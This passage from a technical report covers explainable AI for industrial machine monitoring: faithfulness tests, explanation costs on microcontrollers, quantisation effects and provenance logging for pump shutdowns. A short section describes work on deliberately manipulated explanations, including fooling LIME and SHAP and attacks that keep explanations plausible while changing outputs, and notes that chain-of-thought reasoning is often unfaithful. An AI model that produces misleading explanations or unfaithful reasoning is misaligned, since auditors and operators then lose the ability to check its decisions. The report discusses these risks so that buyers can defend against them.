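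In *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI*, Buck, Cosma and colleagues (2026) used sound recordings from 14 types of machine, some of them toys. They divided each recording's spectrum into five frequency bands, silenced one band at a time, and compared the change in the model's output with the relevance each method had given that band. A rank correlation of 1 means perfect agreement. Occlusion, the method in the second column, blanks small patches of the input and records the change in output.

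| Machine | Occlusion | Grad-CAM | Integrated gradients | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bearing | 0.89 | −0.05 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Fan | 0.98 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Gearbox | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Grinder | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| All 14 types | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.40 |

Grad-CAM's overall figure of 0.54 would have been of very little use to the owner of the bearing. Buck and colleagues also warn that their test favours Occlusion, because the test and Occlusion both remove part of the input and measure the effect. SHAP had a similar advantage in the rolling mill, because it too replaces groups of inputs with baseline values.

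The advantage isn't dependable, though. Jia and colleagues tried RISE, which blanks random parts of an image thousands of times. It beat every network's usual method on the wafers, with deletion areas of 0.09 to 0.13, but on the product photographs it did worse than Grad-CAM for all three networks that used it. Published rankings can help a supplier draw up a shortlist, but the tests have to be rerun on the plant's own model and data.

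Free software can do much of this testing. According to *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification* (2026), the Quantus toolkit includes several stability measures and the correlation test that Jakubowski and colleagues used, while time_interpret includes a deletion measure that Quantus lacks. If a contract requires only "a faithfulness score", the supplier can choose whichever measure makes its explanations look best.

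### Explanations built to mislead

The errors discussed so far were unintentional, but explanations can also be manipulated deliberately. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed that whoever builds the model can make both methods produce misleading explanations. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) found that an attacker can change a classifier's output while its explanation stays plausible. An auditor therefore can't treat a steady, sensible explanation as proof that nobody has tampered with the model or its readings.

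The buyer can make it harder for the supplier to deceive them by choosing test inputs from the plant's own recordings, withholding them from the supplier until the test, and testing the version that runs on the device. Physical faults are even harder for the supplier to prepare for, because the readings reach the model through the same sensors as in normal operation.

### Explanations written by language models

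A language model can turn three contributions into a sentence that an operator can read quickly. If it only rewords the contributions, a tester can compare the sentence with the numbers. Swapping the contributions of vibration and temperature before the language model receives them should change the sentence to match. If the sentence still names vibration as the main cause, it probably reflects what the language model learned about pumps in general.

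Checking is harder when the language model itself judges the readings and explains its judgment. Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that these steps often inaccurately reflect the internal process. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that the steps were generally more faithful in models trained to reason at length, but not entirely faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier experiments that cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it to see how far the answer depended on the written steps. It reports that faithfulness varies with the model and the task. Most of this evidence comes from question answering, so it justifies testing in a plant but does not provide an error rate to plan with.

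Some evaluations of "faithfulness" compare the explanation with the data instead of the model. In *Tiny but Trusted* (2026), six volunteers looked at plotted data and rated whether 50 written explanations of anomalies fitted the plots and avoided unsupported claims. These ratings are useful, but an explanation could get full marks without any connection to how the model reached its answer.

Fluent text can also be wrong about the data. Stanzione and colleagues gave five language models their storage recordings as images, summary statistics or written descriptions. On average, the models correctly named an affected metric in only 1% to 2% of cases, and most reported an anomaly in nearly every series, including healthy ones. Each model had one attempt and no training on the system, so a purpose-built tool might do much better.

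The deletion test also works on written reasons. If the stated reason is vibration, the tester resets vibration to normal and asks the model again several times, because the wording and even the verdict can vary between runs. If the verdict stays the same, it didn't depend on vibration in the way stated.

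## Producing explanations on small devices

Shapley values and LIME both work by rerunning the model on altered readings. A laptop can do this without a noticeable delay, but a battery-powered microcontroller beside a pump may take longer than the operator can wait. The hardware therefore limits which explanation methods a supplier can offer.

### What a microcontroller and a gateway can spare

*Human-Centered Explainable AI for TinyML Edge Devices* (Dehghani, Thakker and colleagues, 2026) gives a memory budget for a Cortex-M7, a fairly powerful microcontroller with 512 kB of working memory and 2,048 kB of flash, the permanent storage that holds the program and the model. The budget reserves 128 kB of working memory for the system and the program's temporary data and 200 kB for the model, which leaves 184 kB for explanations. The model also takes 1,500 kB of flash, leaving 548 kB. These figures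 are planning assumptions, not measurements of a working board.

A gateway has far more memory than the Cortex-M7. Saleh, Pham Dinh and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Network for Industrial IoT Predictive Maintenance*, assume 4 to 8 GB for computers close to the machines and 16 to 64 GB for larger ones that serve several of them. Even 4 GB is about 8,000 times what the Cortex-M7 has.

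The radio link also limits how much data a sensor can send. Mhapsekar and colleagues monitored a rotary valve in a dairy plant with a sensor that sampled vibration about 3,400 times a second along each of three axes. At two bytes per sample, sending the raw waveform would take about 164 kilobits per second, or 6.6 megabits per second for forty such sensors. The sensor node instead reduced the vibration to six summary values per record. If each record covers 0.3 seconds of signal, the node sends 24 bytes rather than 6,144.

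Published energy figures for explanations on microcontrollers are hard to find, so the arithmetic below uses invented numbers. The pump's microcontroller takes 5 milliseconds to run its model once and draws 0.1 watts while computing. Its battery holds 10,000 joules, roughly as much as an AA cell.

### The cost of one explanation

Computing exact Shapley values for the pump's three sensors took eight runs of the model, and each added input doubles that number. A model with 20 inputs needs 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 runs. Sampling reduces the work by running the model on only some combinations of readings and estimating the rest.

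| Calculation | Model runs | Time | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One classification | 1 | 5 ms | 0.0005 J |
| Exact Shapley values, 3 inputs | 8 | 40 ms | 0.004 J |
| 2,048 sampled combinations, 20 inputs, 1 baseline | 2,048 | 10 seconds | 1 J |
| The same with 100 baselines | 204,800 | 17 minutes | 102 J |
| Exact Shapley values, 20 inputs, 1 baseline | 1,048,576 | 87 minutes | 524 J |

Engineers use many baselines because a single healthy reading may be unusual. They calculate the contributions against each of 100 healthy readings and average the results, which takes 100 times as much computation as using one baseline. Even with one baseline, the exact calculation for 20 inputs is not feasible on this device because each explanation would use 5% of the battery.

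The pump's contract allows five seconds, which is enough for 1,000 runs. Exact values for nine inputs take 512 runs, but ten inputs take 1,024 and would miss the deadline by about a tenth of a second, even without network delay. A supplier with 20 inputs could sample only some of the combinations, but the estimates would be noisier and the top-ranked sensor might change from one calculation to the next.

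Grouping the inputs is often better. Shapley values can score groups of inputs as well as single ones, as Vermesan and colleagues note. If the 20 inputs are five summary figures from each of four sensors, the supplier can switch each sensor's five figures together. That leaves 16 combinations, which take 80 milliseconds to run. The result no longer shows which of a sensor's five figures mattered, but the operator only asked which sensor mattered.

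### Cheaper explanations from trees, curves and heatmaps

The figures above assume that the algorithm sees only the model's inputs and outputs. An algorithm that can use the model's structure may need far fewer steps, and decision trees are the clearest case. A tree with four levels checks at most four inputs to reach any result, so the other 16 don't affect that result. The tree version of SHAP works through the possible results of each tree instead of every combination of inputs. For 100 trees with four levels and 16 results each, its work grows with 100 × 16 × 4², or 25,600 small steps. Running the same model more than a million times to cover every combination would take about 400 million comparisons. One common version of tree SHAP handles an unknown reading by weighting each branch by the share of training records that went down it, so a contract that specifies a healthy pump as the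 baseline would rule out that version.

An explainable boosting machine needs even less computation to explain a decision, because it has already computed the explanation in making that decision. Mhapsekar and colleagues note that a prediction takes one lookup per term. With 20 curves and ten pairwise maps, the device looks up 30 numbers and adds them. Those numbers are also the contributions, so the only extra work is to find the largest. The whole model takes only about 60 kB if each curve has 256 steps and each map has 32 by 32 cells, at four bytes per value. Vermesan and colleagues also describe transparent models as needing less computation to evaluate, but caution that they may not perform well enough for the task.

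The dairy study comes closest to measuring such a model in the field. A sensor node with a Cortex-M4 microcontroller sat on the valve's rotor housing and sent vibration summaries over Bluetooth to a Jetson Nano, a small computer with 4 GB of memory. The Jetson Nano trained and ran the models. With the boosting machine, a complete run took 30 seconds and used 1.25 joules and 55% of the memory, including the operating system's share. The best alternative, a linear support vector machine (a model that separates two classes with a flat boundary), took 115 seconds and used 2.10 joules and 77% of the memory.

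These figures are weaker evidence for the boosting machine than they appear. They cover loading the data, training and testing, so they don't measure a single decision or explanation. The linear model's run also included a search for the best settings, while the boosting machine used its defaults. In a separate run without the search, the linear model used 0.37 joules, less than a third of the boosting machine's figure. The energy figures are also doubtful, because 1.25 joules over 30 seconds is an average of 0.04 watts, and Nvidia specifies 5 to 10 watts for the Jetson Nano. Mhapsekar and colleagues describe SHAP's computing demands as excessive but don't report a measurement. They are probably right that the boosting machine suits small devices, but the better argument is that it needs a single lookup per term.

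For camera models, class activation mapping (CAM) produces a heatmap with little extra computation. The network's last layers already contain coarse maps of where it detected various patterns. CAM sums these maps, using the network's own weights for the chosen class. It needs one run of the network, while methods that blank out parts of the image need hundreds or thousands.

Dehghani and colleagues compared 67 versions of such heatmaps on a network that sorts photographs of skin lesions. A batch of 16 images took about 45 milliseconds, including the heatmaps. Reducing a heatmap to black and white added about 0.01 milliseconds to this, and shrinking it to five by five cells added 0.2. They measured these times on their development system, not on a Cortex-M7, so only the proportions are informative. They estimated that the shrunken heatmap would need 9 kB of memory instead of 27.6 kB, but it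 took longer to make, so saving memory does not necessarily save time.

To choose among the 67, they compared faithfulness, stability and the computing resources needed, using Pareto selection, which discards an option only if another is at least as good on every measure and better on one. This kept some useless heatmaps. A heatmap shrunk to a single cell scored 1.00 for stability because it looked the same whatever the input, but only 0.05 for faithfulness, compared with 0.94 for plain CAM. It could still survive the selection because no option could beat its stability. The final step required high faithfulness, which excluded such heatmaps, and selected plain CAM for all three types of user. A plant that adopts this approach should set a minimum for faithfulness before it compares anything else.

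Dehghani and colleagues also asked two language models to suggest explanation methods. Gemini 2.0 Flash proposed five for clinical users, but the team's catalogue listed three of them as unable to run on a microcontroller, and fixed rules then removed those three. An engineer who asks a chatbot which explanation method to install needs a similar check.

### Where to compute the explanation

A supplier can compute explanations on the device (for every decision or only for alarms), on the gateway, or later in the cloud.

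| Placement | Delay | Privacy | If the network fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device, every decision | None beyond the model's own calculation, if the model is readable | Readings can stay at the pump | Explanations continue, and the device stores them |
| Device, alarms only | 40 ms to many minutes after the alarm, depending on the method | Readings can stay at the pump | Explanations of alarms continue, and the device stores them |
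| Gateway | Usually under a second, longer when many alarms arrive together | Readings stay on the site | An internet failure has no effect, but losing the link to the pump stops both alarms and explanations |
| Cloud, later | Minutes to days | Readings leave the site | Explanations wait until the connection returns, and the gateway must keep the readings |

A large advantage of explaining every decision is that an explanation exists even when no alarm sounded. If a stuck sensor hides a failing bearing, the developer can see from the stored explanations that vibration stopped contributing to the model's decisions weeks earlier. The disadvantage is that this uses more energy. A pump model that runs once a second would use about 43 joules a day, and the battery would last about 230 days if it powered nothing else. Computing exact Shapley values for every decision would multiply the energy use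 by eight and reduce the battery life to 29 days. For a boosting machine, the difference would be too small to notice.

Computing explanations only for alarms saves nearly all of that energy, since a healthy pump rarely raises an alarm. The device has to keep a copy of the readings that caused the alarm, because new readings would otherwise overwrite them during the calculation. It should send the alarm before it starts the explanation. If the explanation takes ten seconds and the chip can run only one task at a time, the firmware must interrupt the explanation to run the classifier, or the pump will go unmonitored for ten seconds just after an alarm.

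SEMAS, a system by Saleh and colleagues, also explains only alarms, but it uses a language model. Programs close to the machine turn sensor data into summary figures. An on-site computer combines two anomaly scores in a weighted vote, and when the result passes a threshold, the language model writes an explanation and a recommended action. The cloud adjusts the thresholds and weights by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. It uses SHAP to check each change before sending it to the plant.

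SEMAS has a reported detection time of 1.22 milliseconds per sample on data from a boiler emulator and 0.30 milliseconds on wind turbine records. Writing the explanation takes longer. The paper doesn't report how much longer, but it treats the delay as acceptable because alarms are rare. The experiments ran on a rented cloud server with an A100, a powerful graphics processor, so the times don't show how SEMAS would perform on a gateway in a plant.

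Only 37% of the alarms on the boiler data were correct. Anomalies made up 36.8% of the data, so an alarm on every sample would have been right almost as often. Over 20 incidents, five maintenance engineers still accepted 82% of the recommendations when they came with written explanations, compared with 41% when they did not. If those incidents were typical of the boiler's alarms, more than half of the accepted recommendations were responses to false alarms.

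A gateway can run methods that are too slow for the device. If it runs the 20-input model in 0.1 milliseconds, an explanation from 2,048 samples takes 0.2 seconds. A supplier who tests one alarm at a time will not see the delay that builds up when many pumps raise alarms together. If a power dip sets off alarms on all forty pumps at once, a gateway that handles them one at a time needs eight seconds, and the explanations for the last pumps miss the five-second deadline.

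Singh and Roy (2026), in *Scalable Explainability-as-a-Service (XaaS) for Edge AI Systems*, tried to reduce the gateway's work by reusing explanations. Their system searches a store of earlier explanations for one from a similar input with the same prediction, and generates a new explanation if it finds none that is faithful enough. On average, an explanation took 127 milliseconds on the device, 95 in the cloud and 68 on a nearby server. Reuse brought the average down to 42 milliseconds, with 72% of explanations coming from the store.

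The ranking makes sense because a nearby server computes faster than the device and avoids the trip to the cloud. It also suggests that privacy and outages are stronger reasons than speed to avoid the cloud, at least while the network is working. Singh and Roy varied the network delay by 30% in either direction, which increased their system's response time by 16% to 49%, but they designed the system assuming that a connection exists.

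Their numbers should be treated with some caution. They used a Raspberry Pi, a Jetson Nano and a small PC, and warn that devices with less than 1 GB of memory may struggle. They describe three real-world deployments, including one with 150 devices for quality control in manufacturing, but don't name a site or make clear whether all the devices physically existed. They specify how to measure similarity between images and between texts, but not between sensor readings.

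That omission matters for the pump because reuse, like matching an alarm to past cases, can go wrong when different faults leave similar readings. Reuse is safer on the bottle-cap line, where thousands of nearly identical images pass each hour and a slightly wrong heatmap does little harm.

The cloud is suitable for explanations that are not needed immediately. The maintenance engineer's yearly ranking for forty pumps is due within one working day, which gives a server enough time to compute even exact Shapley values for 20 inputs. Privacy depends on what data the plant sends to the cloud. Motor current and running speed can reveal how much a factory produces and when it stops, and explanations computed from them may reveal the same information. Singh and Roy recommend encrypting stored explanations where privacy is critical.

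Most plants will probably want to combine the device, the gateway and the cloud. If the pump's model is a boosting machine, the device can send the model's three contributions with the alarm, which adds 12 bytes. If the model is a neural network with many inputs, the gateway can compute the explanation after the alarm appears on the screen. Both arrangements keep working when the site loses its internet connection, and the cloud can handle the yearly analysis.

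### Why a quantised model needs new tests

Developers often quantise a model to fit it onto a microcontroller, which means storing its numbers at lower precision. A weight that took four bytes during training takes one byte on the device. The 1,500 kB of flash in the Cortex-M7 budget would hold about 380,000 weights at four bytes each or 1.5 million at one byte. The usual method rounds each number x to the nearest multiple of a fixed step s:

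$$\hat{x} = s \cdot \mathrm{round}(x/s)$$

One byte can hold 256 values. If these values cover bearing temperatures from 0 to 150 °C, each step is about 0.6 °C, and a limit of 80.2 °C in a decision tree is rounded to 80.0 °C. A reading of 80.1 °C then takes a different branch on the device than it did in the developer's tests, so the explanation also changes.

Quantisation can also alter an explanation without altering the decision. Suppose rounding shifts each of the pump classifier's outputs by up to 0.01. An alarm at 0.90 stays well above the threshold of 0.60, so an accuracy test detects nothing. But a Shapley value is built from differences between outputs, and the errors can add up. With three sensors, the gap between vibration and temperature is:

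$$\phi_V - \phi_T = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(V) - v(T)\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(V,I) - v(T,I)\bigr]$$

Here v is the alarm probability when only the readings in brackets are known. If every output moves by 0.01 in the least favourable direction, the gap changes by 0.02. That is too small to reverse this afternoon's gap of 0.30, but in another alarm, where vibration contributed 0.31 and temperature 0.30, the two could swap places and the screen would show a different sensor.

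Rounding also undermines methods that use gradients. It turns the model's smooth output into a staircase that is flat almost everywhere, so the gradient is usually zero and uninformative. Developers therefore tend to compute these explanations on the original full-precision model. The resulting heatmap may describe that model accurately but the one on the device poorly. The same mismatch arises if a gateway uses a full-precision copy of the device's model to explain alarms.

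In the skin-lesion study, Dehghani and colleagues estimate that CAM needs 27.6 kB. This matches one byte for each value in the network's last set of maps, which suggests that they planned the memory for a quantised network. However, they don't mention quantising the network whose heatmaps they tested. Their faithfulness scores may hold for a quantised version, but someone would have to repeat the tests on it to find out.

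Checking stored explanations after a model changes need not take much computation. Singh and Roy check each explanation on 15 altered inputs by comparing the output it predicts with the new model's output. The check found 95.5% of the explanations that no longer held. Without it, average faithfulness fell from 0.923 to 0.887 on their scale, where 1 is perfect agreement. They applied the check to retrained models, but it should also work for quantised ones if the explanation can predict an output, as LIME's linear model can.

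The pump's screen only names a sensor, so the supplier should instead repeat the test of 63 injected faults on the quantised classifier. At eight runs per fault, the calculations take about 2.5 seconds in total. The contract already requires new tests after every change to the model, but a supplier might argue that quantisation does not change the model, so the clause should name quantisation.

### Timing explanations on the pump itself

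None of these four studies timed an explanation on a microcontroller, so a buyer has to ask the supplier for that measurement, which takes ordinary workshop equipment. The supplier programs the chip to raise the voltage on a spare pin when the explanation starts and lower it when the explanation ends, and an oscilloscope measures how long the voltage stays high. A meter on the power supply records the energy used over the same period.

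The five-second limit applies to every alarm, so the supplier should report the slowest of, say, 100 explanations as well as the average. The tester should run some tests with all forty pumps in alarm, some with a weak radio signal and some with the site's internet connection unplugged. The tester should also change a reading while the device is computing an explanation, to confirm that the classifier is still monitoring the pump.

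## Recording the path from sensor reading to action

An explanation that reaches the operator within five seconds may be needed again a year later. Suppose she stops the cooling-water pump after the 0.90 alarm, and the technician who opens it the next morning finds nothing wrong. The stored attribution lists vibration as the main reason for the alarm. It shows how the classifier responded to three input values, but not where they came from, how old they were or what the plant did with the result.

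To trace an action back to sensor readings, a plant needs time-stamped provenance records that link the action to the readings, processing steps, model version and decision behind it. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) treats traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a system used its data, as separate from explainability, and a plant can have either without the other.

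### How a correct attribution can mislead

Suppose the pump's temperature sensor reports in Fahrenheit, and a small program on the microcontroller converts the reading to Celsius. If an update removes that step by mistake, the classifier receives 140 for a bearing at 60 °C. The attribution will correctly identify temperature as the input that triggered the alarm, but it will not show that the conversion is missing. A reading that waited ten minutes in a buffer, or an old value that the program repeated because a new one never arrived, would be just as hard to spot.

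Data from real machines can be ambiguous, imprecisely timed, or late. In *Tiny Machine-Learning Operations within Cyber-Physical Systems*, Scaramuzza and Tamburri (2026) describe a classifier they built for an underwater vehicle that buries power cables at offshore wind farms. The vehicle's roughly 650 data channels mixed depths with elevations, so a rising number could mean that a tool was going down or coming up. The daily progress report for one cable covered nearly three hours, but the sensor traces showed that digging began many minutes into that period. The engineers' office dashboard lagged the vehicle by up to 15 minutes.

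The plant can also change between a decision and its effect, which D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues (2026) call the execution gap in *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems*. In their example, planning software decides to restart a conveyor, and an operator pauses the line to clear a jam while the command is on its way. The command is still well formed, but the conditions that justified it no longer hold. In tests with software controllers, a program checked a copy of the plant's state before releasing each command. This check missed pauses that came anywhere from a few milliseconds to more than 100 milliseconds after the command was submitted, but checks inside the controller that owned the state caught them.

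One timestamp per action is therefore not enough. Suppose a later version of the pump's classifier can stop the pump by itself when the standby pump is available, and a technician takes the standby out of service 80 milliseconds after the decision but before the motor stops. An investigator who has only the stopping time will conclude that the system stopped the last working pump even though its data showed the standby was unavailable. She needs the times when the system made the decision, when it released the command and when the motor stopped. She also needs the version number of the plant state that the decision relied on, with the number increasing each time the state changes. D'Agati and colleagues found that only comparing version numbers revealed a pause that had since been undone, because the state looked the same as before.

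### What each record needs

In *IoXT* ("Internet of Explainable Things"), Georgiades (2026) proposes a minimum record for each step between a sensor and an actuator (a device that acts on the plant, such as a valve or motor switch). The table adapts his fields to the pump, and its entries are invented.

| Field | Entry for the pump | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Pump 17, vibration sensor | The reading could belong to the pump beside it |
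| Time and clock error | 14:03:04.240 UTC, ±50 ms | Nobody can put events from two devices in order |
| Parent records | For the classifier's output: the three readings it used | The alarm has no link to its evidence |
| Calibration | Version 12 | A wrongly scaled reading looks like a real change |
| Software and model versions | Averaging program 3.1, classifier 5 | Engineers rerun the wrong model |
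| Data quality | Sensor check passed, no samples missing | A stuck sensor looks healthy |
| Integrity protection | A code computed from the record's contents | Someone can edit the record unnoticed |

Clock error should have its own entry because cheap clocks drift. A quartz clock that is off by 20 parts per million gains or loses about 1.7 seconds a day, so after a month without synchronisation two devices' clocks can differ by a minute or more. Numbering the readings makes it possible to spot a missing one, such as when reading 4,017 arrives straight after 4,015.

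Sensor settings belong in the records too. Faubel and colleagues, who designed a machine-learning pipeline for the EXPLAIN project, want it to track each sensor's location and settings such as sampling frequency. A sensor that samples vibration 1,000 times a second can't capture frequencies above 500 Hz, so an engineer who doesn't know the sampling rate may conclude that a bearing is healthy because the data shows no high-pitched knock.

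People's decisions need records too. *KAPPS* (2026), a design for factories that learn from their own operation, requires the system to store every decision with its actor, context, observed state and outcome. For the pump, that means recording who pressed stop, what was on her screen and whether the motor stopped.

Plants may soon have a clearer idea of which log fields they must keep by law. VDE, the German electrical engineering association, reports that a draft European standard for the AI Act's logging duties refers to ISO/IEC 24970, which ISO lists as under publication.

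### Protecting the records from editing

The usual integrity code is a hash, a short number that almost certainly changes if anyone alters the record. If each record also contains the previous record's hash, anyone who changes an old record must recalculate every later hash. An intruder can still delete the end of the log, because the remaining records form a valid chain. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which tested such protection mostly on synthetic records from software agents, concludes that detecting this deletion after an intrusion requires copies on another machine.

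After an accident, the plant or its supplier may also have a reason to edit the log. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) compares a log that an operator keeps about itself to an aircraft crew's logbook, which may be honest and careful but requires readers to trust the crew. A flight recorder is more convincing because someone else built and sealed it. The paper suggests combining the log with evidence from a security chip that the operator didn't make, to confirm the identity of the machine writing the log.

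None of this makes a reading true. If the bracket on the vibration sensor is loose, the hash will faithfully protect a wrong number.

### Tracing back from an action and forward from a sensor

Georgiades's paper, a first-version preprint, proposes requirements and measures that he has not tried in a plant. He lists how much bandwidth, memory, storage and energy they would use as an open question. The measures are still useful because a buyer could write them into a contract today.

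The proposal treats the records as a graph, in which each record is a point and an arrow leads from it to whatever used it. Tracing back from an action a means collecting every sensor reading s from which a chain of arrows leads to a:

$$S(a) = \{\, s : s \leadsto a \,\}$$

For the pump's shutdown, this should return the vibration, temperature and current readings, along with the processing steps and versions on the way. Tracing forward starts from a sensor that someone has found to be faulty between times t₀ and t₁, and collects every action that its readings fed into:

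$$A(s;[t_0,t_1]) = \{\, a : s \leadsto a \text{ between } t_0 \text{ and } t_1 \,\}$$

If a technician finds the vibration sensor's bracket loose on 20 June, and the last inspection was on 3 June, staff can use the recorded links between readings and actions to list every alarm and shutdown in those 17 days that used the sensor. Without these links, someone would have to search the logs of the control system, the gateway and the maintenance department by hand.

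The forward formula returns only actions, so it misses alarms that never sounded because a sensor was stuck. These may be the worst result of a stuck sensor. The plant can capture these cases by also recording the classifier's "normal" outputs as decisions.

Traces have to remain intact through every device they pass through. Many older industrial protocols carry little besides a value, so a gateway that translates into one of them may discard the identity, time and parent records. Georgiades would require the gateway to preserve these fields or report which ones it dropped. I expect this requirement to be the hardest to meet in an existing plant, because it may mean replacing equipment that otherwise works.

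### A shutdown with one missing link

Georgiades's main rule is "No Orphan Actuation". Every critical action must have a complete trace to the decision that authorised it and the evidence behind that decision, or carry an explicit mark that it is degraded or non-conformant. He defines trace completeness as the number of required links that an auditor can verify, divided by the number required:

$$C_{\text{trace}} = \frac{\text{verified links}}{\text{required links}}$$

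Suppose the plant classes a pump shutdown as critical and requires eight links:

1. from the vibration reading to the classifier's output
2. from the temperature reading to the classifier's output
3. from the motor-current reading to the classifier's output
4. from the classifier's output to the gateway's alarm message
5. from the alarm message to the alarm on the screen
6. from the alarm on the screen to the operator's decision to stop
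7. from her decision to the stop command
8. from the stop command to the motor's confirmation that it has stopped

The gateway was restarting when the device sent its temperature record, so the auditor finds only seven of the eight records. Completeness is 7/8 = 0.875, and the plant must mark the shutdown as degraded. An investigator who sees the mark will know that tracing back will return vibration and current but no temperature, and that she shouldn't conclude from this that the bearing was cool.

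The score would also be 0.875 if the seventh link were missing, but then nobody could show that the command came from the operator. An auditor should therefore check which link is missing before looking at the score. The buyer should write the list of links, because a supplier could leave temperature off it and score 7 out of 7 for the same records.

Georgiades also defines an orphan-actuation rate, the share of critical actions whose completeness is below 1. If the plant had 40 critical shutdowns in a year and two had incomplete traces, the rate would be 0.05. Marking those two as degraded satisfies the rule but doesn't lower the rate. The completeness check should run after the action, at least for a shutdown, because a pump about to seize shouldn't keep running while the gateway looks for a missing record.

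A complete trace may still have its events in the wrong order. Georgiades counts a violation when a step's timestamp is later than that of the step that used its result, by more than the allowed clock error. Suppose the classifier's output is stamped 14:03:05 and the gateway's alarm message 14:03:02, because the gateway's clock is three seconds slow. One of the seven links is then out of order, and temporal consistency is 1 − 1/7, or about 0.86. This check can't detect every clock error. If the vibration sensor's clock were five minutes slow, its readings would look old but still come before the alarm.

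His measure of how fresh the evidence was has a more serious weakness. It subtracts the time of the newest record from the time of the action, so if the motor-current reading is one second old, the result is one second even when the temperature reading is fifteen minutes old. For the pump, reporting the age of each sensor's reading separately would be safer.

### How much to store

A record with all these fields might take 200 bytes. At one record a second, a single stream produces about 17 MB a day (200 bytes × 86,400 seconds), or 6.3 GB a year. A year of these records fits on a cheap memory card, but a plant has many streams, and raw waveforms are far larger. The waveform figures below assume the data rate of the sensor in the dairy valve study, about 20 kB a second.

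| Data kept | Storage for one year |
|---|---|
| One 200-byte record a second, one stream | 6.3 GB |
| The same for three sensors on each of forty pumps | 757 GB |
| Raw vibration waveform, one pump | about 640 GB |
| Raw vibration waveform, forty pumps | about 26 TB |
| Raw waveform for 15 minutes around each of 100 alarms | 1.8 GB |

The last row uses a method that Georgiades compares to a flight recorder. The system stores a short stretch of recent data, continually overwriting the oldest, and when something serious happens it locks the data from around the event against changes. Holding the ten minutes before an alarm takes about 12 MB per pump, or 490 MB for forty pumps. A gateway with 4 GB of memory can hold that if the network can carry the waveforms to it. The Cortex-M7 microcontroller with 184 kB of free memory could hold only about nine seconds, so recording the full ten minutes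 on the pump would require an extra memory chip.

Freezing a window of data saves a lot of space but depends on something triggering it. A stuck sensor raises no alarm, so the system would overwrite the evidence of a missed failure. Wear that develops over months begins long before any fifteen-minute window. Tracing forward from a faulty sensor also fails if the plant has discarded most of the data from that period. Full logging avoids these problems, but the plant has to commit resources to it before knowing whether it will ever be useful. *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems* (2025) gives this as one reason for the limited use of provenance tools.

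For the pump, it makes sense to keep compact records all the time and raw waveforms only around alarms. Most of each 200-byte record repeats from one second to the next, because the calibration and software versions change perhaps a few times a year. If the gateway stores those details once and each record refers to them, the record might shrink to 40 bytes and the stream to 1.3 GB a year. The records should still include all the classifier's inputs, which is easy because there are only three. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes complete inputs as necessary for reconstructing an incident, but acknowledges that storage costs and privacy limit how long companies can keep them.

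### Keeping explanations with the model they describe

To reproduce the contributions of 0.55, 0.25 and 0.05 in the pump example, an engineer needs the classifier that raised the alarm, the three readings, the baseline and the version of the program that calculated the explanation. For LIME or a sampled version of SHAP, she also needs the random seed. Explanation software usually doesn't keep all this together. According to *X-SYS* (2026), most explanation toolkits produce static output and do not manage stored results or keep them consistent between sessions.

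The pipeline that Faubel and colleagues designed versions explanation methods alongside models. It must track each model's data sets, how the developers split them for training and testing, the model's initial state and the software libraries. It must also track which explanation methods belong to each model, and the explanations they generated for each combination of model and data. A registry stores both models and explanation methods, and the part of the system that runs them logs their inputs and outputs. An engineer could then look up an old alarm and find the explanation from that day without recomputing it.

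In 2023 the team had built only some of this. MLflow, a widely used tool for managing models, could store and track the explanations, but operators could not yet give feedback on them. The EXPLAIN project's guidebook, ITEA's *Human-Centered XAI for Process Industries Guidebook*, describes a later stage, when several companies were using the architecture. The architecture's registry also holds the performance of each explanation method, so the result of the pump's 63 fault tests would fit there. The guidebook recommends running demanding explanation methods as separate services, so their version numbers can change independently of the model's. *Human-centric, explainable AI for process industries*, published by ITEA, the European research programme to which EXPLAIN belonged, reports that the project published the software for on-site use and that four prototypes reached at least level 6 on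 the nine-level technology readiness scale. Viking Analytics has released one of them, a vibration monitoring tool, as a commercial product, and Prodrive uses another internally for visual inspection. These results don't show that a plant could recover an explanation after five years.

The preparation of the inputs needs version control too. Scaramuzza and Tamburri listed the data channel, calculation and time window for every input to their cable-burying model in a short text file. One input was the variance of a load between 100 and 70 seconds earlier. If an engineer changed that window, the input could still be called "load variance", but an attribution to it would mean something different. The file was under version control, so the change would be recorded.

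Old models take up little space. If a classifier fills the 1,500 kB reserved for it in flash memory and gets a new version every year, 30 years of versions need 45 MB. Keeping the hardware and software to run them is harder. A plant may still have the file for a 2027 model but not the chip or software libraries it ran on, and a rebuilt version may round numbers differently. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) warns that investigators who examine only an approximation of the original system need a principled way to state how uncertain their findings are. A simple precaution for the pump is to rerun one old alarm from the stored files every year and check that the probability is still 0.90.

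### Taking part in a decision is different from causing it

The trace of the shutdown lists all three of the pump's sensors without distinguishing between them. The counterfactuals showed that the alarm would have sounded even if the motor current had been normal. The trace shows that the motor current reading was used in the decision, but to find out whether it mattered, an engineer has to change the reading and rerun the stored classifier.

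Georgiades gives the example of a valve that closes based on readings from three sensors, shortly before an incident. If one sensor later proves faulty, tracing its readings forward shows which other actions used them, but that doesn't prove that the sensor caused the incident. The error in its reading might have been too small to affect the decision, or the incident might have happened even with the valve open.

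The recorded link between the alarm and the operator's decision is especially open to doubt. A control system may record that link only because she pressed stop a minute after the alarm appeared, even if she stopped the pump because a colleague had phoned to say it sounded rough. If the screen prompts her for a reason when she stops the pump, the plant has her own account as well as the order of events.

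A cause can also lie outside the records. If a blocked strainer upstream made the pump vibrate and the strainer had no sensor, the trace could have all eight links and a completeness of 1 but still omit the blockage.

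## Showing explanations to operators

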